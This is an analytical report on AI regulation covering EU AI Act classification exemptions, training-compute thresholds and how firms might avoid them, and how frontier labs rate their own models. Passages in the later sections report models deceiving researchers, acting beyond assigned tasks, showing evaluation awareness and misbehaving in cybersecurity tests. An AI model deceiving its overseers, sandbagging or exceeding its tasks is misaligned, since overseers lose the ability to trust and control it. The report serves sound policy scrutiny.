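The Commission's draft also treats several modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, even if some would be exempt on their own. So a company selling hiring software can't offer one module that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores, and then claim an exemption for each. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A module keeps its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and its output doesn't feed into the examination of an individual case.

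This resembles the British courts' question of whether one part of a building scheme can function without the other. It should work well when one vendor sells all the modules. Responsibility for the combined system is less clear when an employer buys the three modules from three companies, each of which can truthfully say it sells only a component. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibility in such supply chains.

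The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not published the final text by mid-November, and the examples could still change.

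### Ways around the rules

In 2025, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian examined the Act as an adversary would and produced the most systematic account of how companies might avoid it. They sort avoidance strategies by whether a company is trying to stay outside the Act altogether, qualify for an exemption, or keep out of a more heavily regulated category. Three of the strategies are especially relevant to the high-risk tier.

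The first is token human review, in which a company adds a person to approve the system's output and then argues that this person makes the decision. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement can't change what a system is for, and a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring it. In the draft's example, software that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A human reviewer can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, so there is still some room to argue about how much the reviewer does.

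Another strategy is to wrap an AI model in conventional code. A hiring company might have a model score applicants, pass the scores through fixed rules such as "invite everyone above 80", and describe the product as rule-based software. The Commission's approach to split systems should defeat this if an authority looks inside the product, because the model's scores still determine the result. But a customer or inspector may not be able to tell from the outside that the product contains a model.

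A company can also relabel a specialised product as general-purpose. For example, it could call the same hiring tool a "workplace assistant" for comparing documents. Under the draft, the broad label helps only if the provider excludes hiring consistently, in every document. If employers then use the product for hiring anyway, they become responsible. To hold the provider responsible, an authority would have to show that the exclusion was a pretence, perhaps from sales emails or from features that only a recruiter would need.

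These are hypotheses, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no provider has had to claim the exemption and no authority has found a false claim. The evidence for them comes from other fields, where developers have split roads into sections and built solar farms just below a limit. Those cases are good evidence that some companies respond when a small change in a project brings a large change in duties, but weak evidence of how many AI providers will do so. The number could be higher because a false description of hiring software is easier to write than a smaller solar farm is to build, or lower because large employers may insist on proof of compliance before they buy.

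### Wachter's criticism and the argument from proportionality

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, argued in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that lobbying by technology companies and member states had weakened the Act. She criticised its heavy reliance on self-regulation and self-certification, its weak oversight and its broad exceptions. The exemption fits all three complaints because the provider that benefits from it also decides whether it applies.

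Lawmakers defend the arrangement as proportionate. Annex III describes uses in broad terms, so without an exemption it would cover software that only sorts applications into folders. Making the supplier go through the full high-risk procedure would cost a lot and protect nobody. Lawmakers made the same argument for the shorter registration form in the 2026 amendment, on the grounds that exempted systems do not pose a significant risk.

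The argument for having an exemption is convincing, but the argument for letting providers register less information about exempted systems is weaker. It assumes that providers have classified their systems correctly, which the register is supposed to help authorities check. A harmless system needs very little public information, but nobody can distinguish it from a falsely exempted one, which needs more, without examining the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption.

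Under the Act, the Commission must delete any of the four conditions if solid evidence shows that keeping it would leave people less well protected. It may also add conditions if similar evidence shows that harmless systems are being classified as high-risk. Somebody would have to check a sample of exempted systems and count the mistakes to gather either kind of evidence, but the Act doesn't require anyone to do so.

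### How often honest people get it wrong

Some providers will claim the exemption wrongly without meaning to avoid their duties. No one has yet measured how often this will happen, but a few studies give an idea of how hard it is to classify systems correctly.

The oldest of these studies, appliedAI's 2023 review of 106 company systems, is now mainly of historical interest. It left the risk tier of 40% of the systems unclear, but lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so much of that uncertainty came from the drafts. When the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified German start-ups under the later text, it could place all but 11%. The two studies used different samples and methods, but the final law seems easier to apply than the drafts were.

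Only Hanif and colleagues measured accuracy. It was slightly higher with their decision tree, at 72%, but each condition had only 32 answers, so the improvement could be chance. The true rate with the tree could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The test used a draft of the Act, so it doesn't measure how well providers will apply the four conditions, but it does suggest that a flow chart alone won't eliminate honest errors.

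Schnitzer and colleagues asked employees how difficult they found classification and how confident they were, but neither answer shows whether they chose the right tier. Of the 67 who used the classification tool alone, 46 reported no difficulty with particular questions. But someone who takes "preparatory" in its everyday sense would answer the question about the CV tool quickly, report no difficulty and choose the wrong tier, while a colleague who hesitated might get it right. The employees surveyed also worked for a large company, which could presumably give them more legal support than a start-up has.

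The Commission's own draft can easily leave a careful reader unsure which tier applies. Software that scores the creditworthiness of natural persons is on the high-risk list, and the Commission states that sole traders count as natural persons, meaning individuals rather than companies, in their commercial activity. But its next example is a system that scores the owner of a small business that is not a separate legal entity, and it concludes that this system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A provider of credit software for self-employed plumbers could find support for either tier on the same page, and an authority would have difficulty calling it evasion if the provider chose the lower one.

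## Training-compute thresholds for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, the tier depends more on the amount of compute used in training than on the meaning of words like "preparatory". The EU, California and New York all use this figure to decide which developers face heavier duties, and developers often calculate it before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

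### Why regulators count computation

Lawmakers mainly worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer has to plan and pay for the training computation in advance. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) and more training data have generally been more capable, and training compute combines the two in one figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for using compute, but describe it as an imperfect proxy.

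The guidelines contain two thresholds. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also apply to open-source models.

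The AI Act treats training compute only as evidence of capability. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best is therefore also in the systemic-risk tier, but its provider doesn't have to tell anyone, because only compute figures currently trigger the duty to notify.

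### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a provider can use a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

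Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the EU threshold. The same model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Some models use only a fraction of them for each token, so an outsider who knows only the total number of parameters could overestimate the compute several times over.

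The other common method is to multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve. Suppose a company runs 4,000 chips for 70 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40% of their peak, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, but at 45% it is 1.09 × 10^25, just above it.

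The European Commission lets providers choose any method that they judge accurate to within 30%, provided they document their assumptions. An honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore correspond to a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also pick the most favourable assumption at every step and remain within the margin. An auditor could check those assumptions against the developer's logs, and a cloud company that rented out the chips would have its own record of the hours they were used.

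### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider should estimate its model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, since later training may push the total above it.

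In its notification, a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit test results or forecasts along with details such as the model's design and training data. The obvious argument is that the model is less advanced than the best models at the time, which should become easier to argue each year for a model just over the threshold. The Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because a provider needs them only if there is a risk to manage.

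The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the provider leaves the upper tier, but the Commission can reverse the decision if the facts change or the provider misled it. This arrangement is much stronger than the Article 6(3) exemption because the provider has to convince the Commission before it can leave the upper tier.

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the types of input and output the model handles. The provider's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider should have notified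 the Commission but didn't, the duties apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission may fine the provider.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The 405-billion-parameter model would be in the EU's upper tier but well below California's threshold.

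SB 53 adds a revenue test. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic information about each model, though they too must report critical safety incidents. Revenue is harder to misstate than compute because accountants and tax authorities check it, but it's a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors and $400 million in sales would stay in the lighter tier regardless of its model's capabilities.

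According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. This would currently be difficult because developers don't have to include training compute in their public reports on new models.

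New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

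Unlike California, New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to include details such as owners, addresses and contacts, but not training compute. The new state office that receives the statements can ask for more information.

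| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer must report its compute | Yes, above the threshold | No | Only if the state office asks |
| Models below the threshold | Commission can designate them | Outside the law | Outside the law |

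### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

One way is distillation, which the original New York bill defined as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger one but includes the compute used to generate training text with the larger model, unless that text is public.

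Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A new model with 30 billion parameters then trains on ten trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though it learned from a model whose training compute was nearly four times the threshold.

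If the company also sells the larger model in the EU, that model is in the upper tier and the Commission knows about it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A company may therefore be able to keep the larger model in-house and sell only the smaller one.

The bill New York's lawmakers passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The amended definition has no such clause, and JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that California's law doesn't explicitly cover distilled models either. Counting the larger model's training in full toward the distilled model's total would give even a tiny model that runs on a phone the same status as the larger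 one. New York's original cost threshold was a reasonable way to avoid that, and it's a pity the state dropped it.

A model can also become more capable by doing more computation at run time. It might write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem 50 times and choose the best attempt. The EU count covers computation that improves a model before deployment, including reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason at length, but not the reasoning it later does for a customer. Two services built on the same model have the same training compute even if one uses 100 times as much computation per question.

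Run-time computation is an expensive way to avoid a training-compute threshold, because someone pays for it with every question. It is more of a problem for the use of training compute as a proxy for capability. Customers can have a model make extra attempts at a question, so even an honest provider may not know how capable its model will be in use.

A single company can't stay below a compute threshold by splitting the training into several runs. The guidelines treat everything that a provider or its contractors do to a model, from the main training run onwards, as work on the same model. A developer that merges two models also has to add up their compute, so two models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each count as one at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

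The rules are weaker when the firms are unrelated. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a firm modifying someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total is over the threshold, but the second firm used only 22% of the original compute, so on the arithmetic alone neither firm has to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, though, and the Commission could still hold the second firm responsible if its work significantly changed what the model can do.

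New York's law defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should cover firms that agree to divide a training run between them. California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together for its revenue test but has no matching rule for compute. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

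Developers also have some freedom in deciding which computation to count. The table applies the EU guidelines to an invented model.

| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.5 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.6 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 | No |
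| Training separate models that score the answers | 0.5 | No |
| Safety testing | 0.2 | No |

The counted total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the company published its synthetic data, the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate it would no longer count, and the total would fall to 8.7 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Publishing the data would help competitors, so few companies would do it just to lower their counted total.

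People counting compute honestly could disagree about failed experiments. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but the compute for an entirely abandoned experiment doesn't. A developer that rejects nearly everything from a large batch could plausibly describe it as either filtered samples or an abandoned experiment.

### The first year of notifications

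EU providers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but for the first year it couldn't penalise those that didn't. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of evidence that a compute figure is false.

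The Commission doesn't seem to have published the number of notifications, and no classification dispute appears to have become public. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates, chiefly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation used to train AI models. Second-hand reports of its counts conflict. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reports 12 "notable" models for April 2026, while Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* reports more than 30 a month later. Developers are unlikely to have released that many large models in a few weeks, so the counts probably cover different sets.

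Independent estimates are also rough. If an outsider's guesses for parameters and tokens could each be wrong by a factor of two, a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25. That is accurate enough to identify a provider that is far over the threshold and hasn't notified anyone, but not to settle a dispute about a model close to the threshold.

### Avoidance or drift

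There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below a compute threshold. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of any kind under the AI Act in 2025, although they cite other researchers who consider its compute thresholds easy to game. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because enforcement is only a few months old and most compute figures are private. Looking for bunching just below the threshold wouldn't help much either. The study of American air permits covered more than 46,000 facilities, whereas perhaps a few dozen models are near or above 10^25 FLOP, and the error in each compute estimate would obscure any bunching.

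Efficiency gains explain most of what is visible so far. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to the threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, a level that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. Developers have good reason to want those savings regardless of the law, since 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million if a chip like those in the earlier example rents for $2 an hour and averages 40% of its peak speed.

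The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is becoming too low if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, since models well behind the leaders now exceed it. It is becoming too high if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, because developers can reach that level with less computation each year. The Act's definition is closer to the first aim, but people worried about weapons have more reason to care about the second.

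Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and Pinsent Masons says it has a statutory duty to do so when necessary. But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the existing threshold within months. The July 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25.

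Lobbying for a higher threshold is lawful and public, but it suggests that some companies near the threshold would prefer to be below it. Proof of avoidance would have to come from inside a company. Cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP shortly before training would be suspicious, especially if the company had the chips and money for the larger run. Even then, the developer would actually have used less compute. If a company trained at 1.1 × 10^25 and recorded 9.5 × 10^24, the recorded figure would be within the 30% margin, so the Commission would need evidence that the company had known the true figure.

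### The case for the threshold

A compute threshold costs little to apply because developers have to estimate training compute anyway to plan the run. Tests of what a model can do come later, cost more, and give results that depend on how hard the testers try. The threshold also means that the many smaller developers far below it don't have to test for catastrophic risks.

Checking is also easier because there are so few cases. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is far too few to check thousands of hiring and credit systems, but the unit could examine every notification for a few dozen large models. The possible fines are also large enough to deter underreporting. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine would be €300 million, far more than it could plausibly save by leaving out some synthetic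 data.

The defence is strongest where the threshold is only a first filter. In the EU, providers can argue that a model above the threshold should not be covered, and the Commission can add models below it, so errors in either direction can be corrected. California and New York have neither procedure, and their threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. An efficient or distilled model below that threshold stays outside both laws until lawmakers change the definition.

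The EU's process for reclassifying models below the compute threshold is still untested. Once a model is on sale, anyone can run benchmarks on it, and the scientific panel can alert the Commission if the results suggest it is too capable for the lower tier. Before release, the Commission may know nothing about the model. Capability tests would be a more direct basis for the tiers than compute, but developers would run most of the early tests themselves.

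## How AI companies rate their own frontier models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already test their models for dangerous abilities. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own definitions, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. There are few frontier models, and the companies usually publish each model's ratings at release in a long document called a system card. Outsiders therefore rarely have to search for undeclared cases, except among models that a company uses only internally, but it is harder for them to judge whether a published rating is right.

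### Who decides

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The third threshold is for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, and the fourth is for AI that automates research, including research on AI itself.

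Anthropic's own specialists assess the models and draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

Anthropic now commits to less when a model crosses a threshold than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The February 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops, the least careful ones will set the pace.

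The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026) but kept the 2025 framework as the foundation.

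Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. According to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind releases a model widely. The company says it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". An analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

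### Why a test gives a lower bound

A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but a model's failure on the test is much weaker evidence that it can't. The result depends on the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the testers' skill. Suppose a model succeeds at planning a dangerous procedure in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but someone who tries 20 times and can recognise a good answer has an 88% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9^20). Better tools, or letting the model reason step by step, might also raise the 10% success rate. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and a determined attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did.

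In a review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a large underestimate low. Outside testers have the same problem when they are short of time. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the results from Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as a lower bound because testing time was limited.

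A safety margin can compensate for weak testing. In its first policy, Anthropic aimed for tests that would give warning while a model was still at a sixth of the scale at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic dropped that figure in 2024 because nobody could predict the margin with confidence, and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the threshold.

Tests also become less informative once a model gets nearly everything right, because its score no longer shows how much more it can do. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that such abilities are getting harder to measure. Results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being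 tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Higher ratings without proof

If a low score can't rule out a dangerous ability, a cautious company will raise the rating before it has proof. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to release a model only if the model was far enough from the threshold or had the stronger safeguards known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and better security against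 theft of the model.

Eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal the model and that the weapons danger came from giving many people access. That is plausible, but Anthropic was able to loosen its own rule just before the rule took effect, which a factory owner can't do with a permit.

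OpenAI took a similar approach to its first High ratings. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same rating on the advisory group's recommendation. In late 2025 it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected later models to reach High soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

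These ratings led the companies to restrict their own products. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full automated access to GPT-5.3-Codex and limited sensitive security work to vetted professionals. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of its abilities. When Anthropic released a successor to the public in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those sessions presumably involved dangerous requests.

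Nobody has established what these models could do, so we can't tell whether any of them were placed in too high a tier. A company that chooses the higher tier whenever it is unsure should expect to be wrong sometimes, but the public loses little from those mistakes.

But a high rating protects people only if the safeguards work. The same blog post on the August 2026 risk report describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed. As a result, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons.

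### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an argument about what a High rating requires. Five days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

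OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. The company said a model needs those safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it, and published the clarification alongside the product that benefited from it. The company may have intended this reading all along, since a model that needs constant direction has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also promotes the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Doing long tasks under a person's supervision is different from long-range autonomy, and the dispute is over where to draw the line between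 them.

The original rules gave outsiders little help with such questions. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. It also objected that the threshold refers to automating attacks, even though a model might make human hackers much more capable well before it could replace them.

### A cancelled model and a "low" risk

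On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not "quite" met its safety bar, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October as a major improvement at working without human help.

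This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a product that a company wants to sell. It is less informative about capability ratings, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether an earlier model with a similar record had passed.

Anthropic reached the opposite decision about Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low", one step higher than the "very low" rating of early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

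In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts the "low" rating and thinks most such decisions turn out well. But he describes the method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and he asks Anthropic to specify in advance what result would trigger the higher biology threshold.

### The threshold for automated research

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about automated AI research, the closest rating decision so far. Under Anthropic's current policy, its models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress has reached twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

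Anthropic arrived at this definition in stages. Until February 2026 it also had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and too subjective. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current text has no entry-level threshold. In April it specified that doubling referred to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. *Section 2* puts the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, so that model would have easily crossed the threshold if doubling had referred to productivity. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

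Each change has a reasonable argument behind it. Researchers who work four times as fast may still have to wait for the same computers, and Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. Anthropic also published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, much as the old threshold would have required. But every change made the threshold harder to reach while the models were getting closer to it.

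In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

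METR then made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025, compared with the preceding year and a half. The table gives the results as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
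| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Some of the estimates are above two and others are below, so the exact wording of the threshold matters. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it by 80%, to 1.8 times. Under the policy, the doubling need only be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, and 80% is surely substantial. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration". If that phrase means that AI alone must double the pace, 1.8 times would not meet the threshold.

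METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. She also noted that Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and still did not declare that the threshold had been crossed.

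In 2025, a doubt like this would probably have been enough to move a model to a higher tier, because Anthropic had to show that the model was far from the threshold. Now Anthropic has to determine that the model has met the threshold before moving it up. The same evidence can therefore lead to a lower rating than it would have a year earlier, without anyone misreporting a test result.

### What outside reviewers could see

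Reviewers' access has grown. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), when METR reviewed GPT-5 in 2025, it examined the model's written reasoning and received OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. In another 2025 review, METR saw the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher autonomy threshold for Opus 4. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

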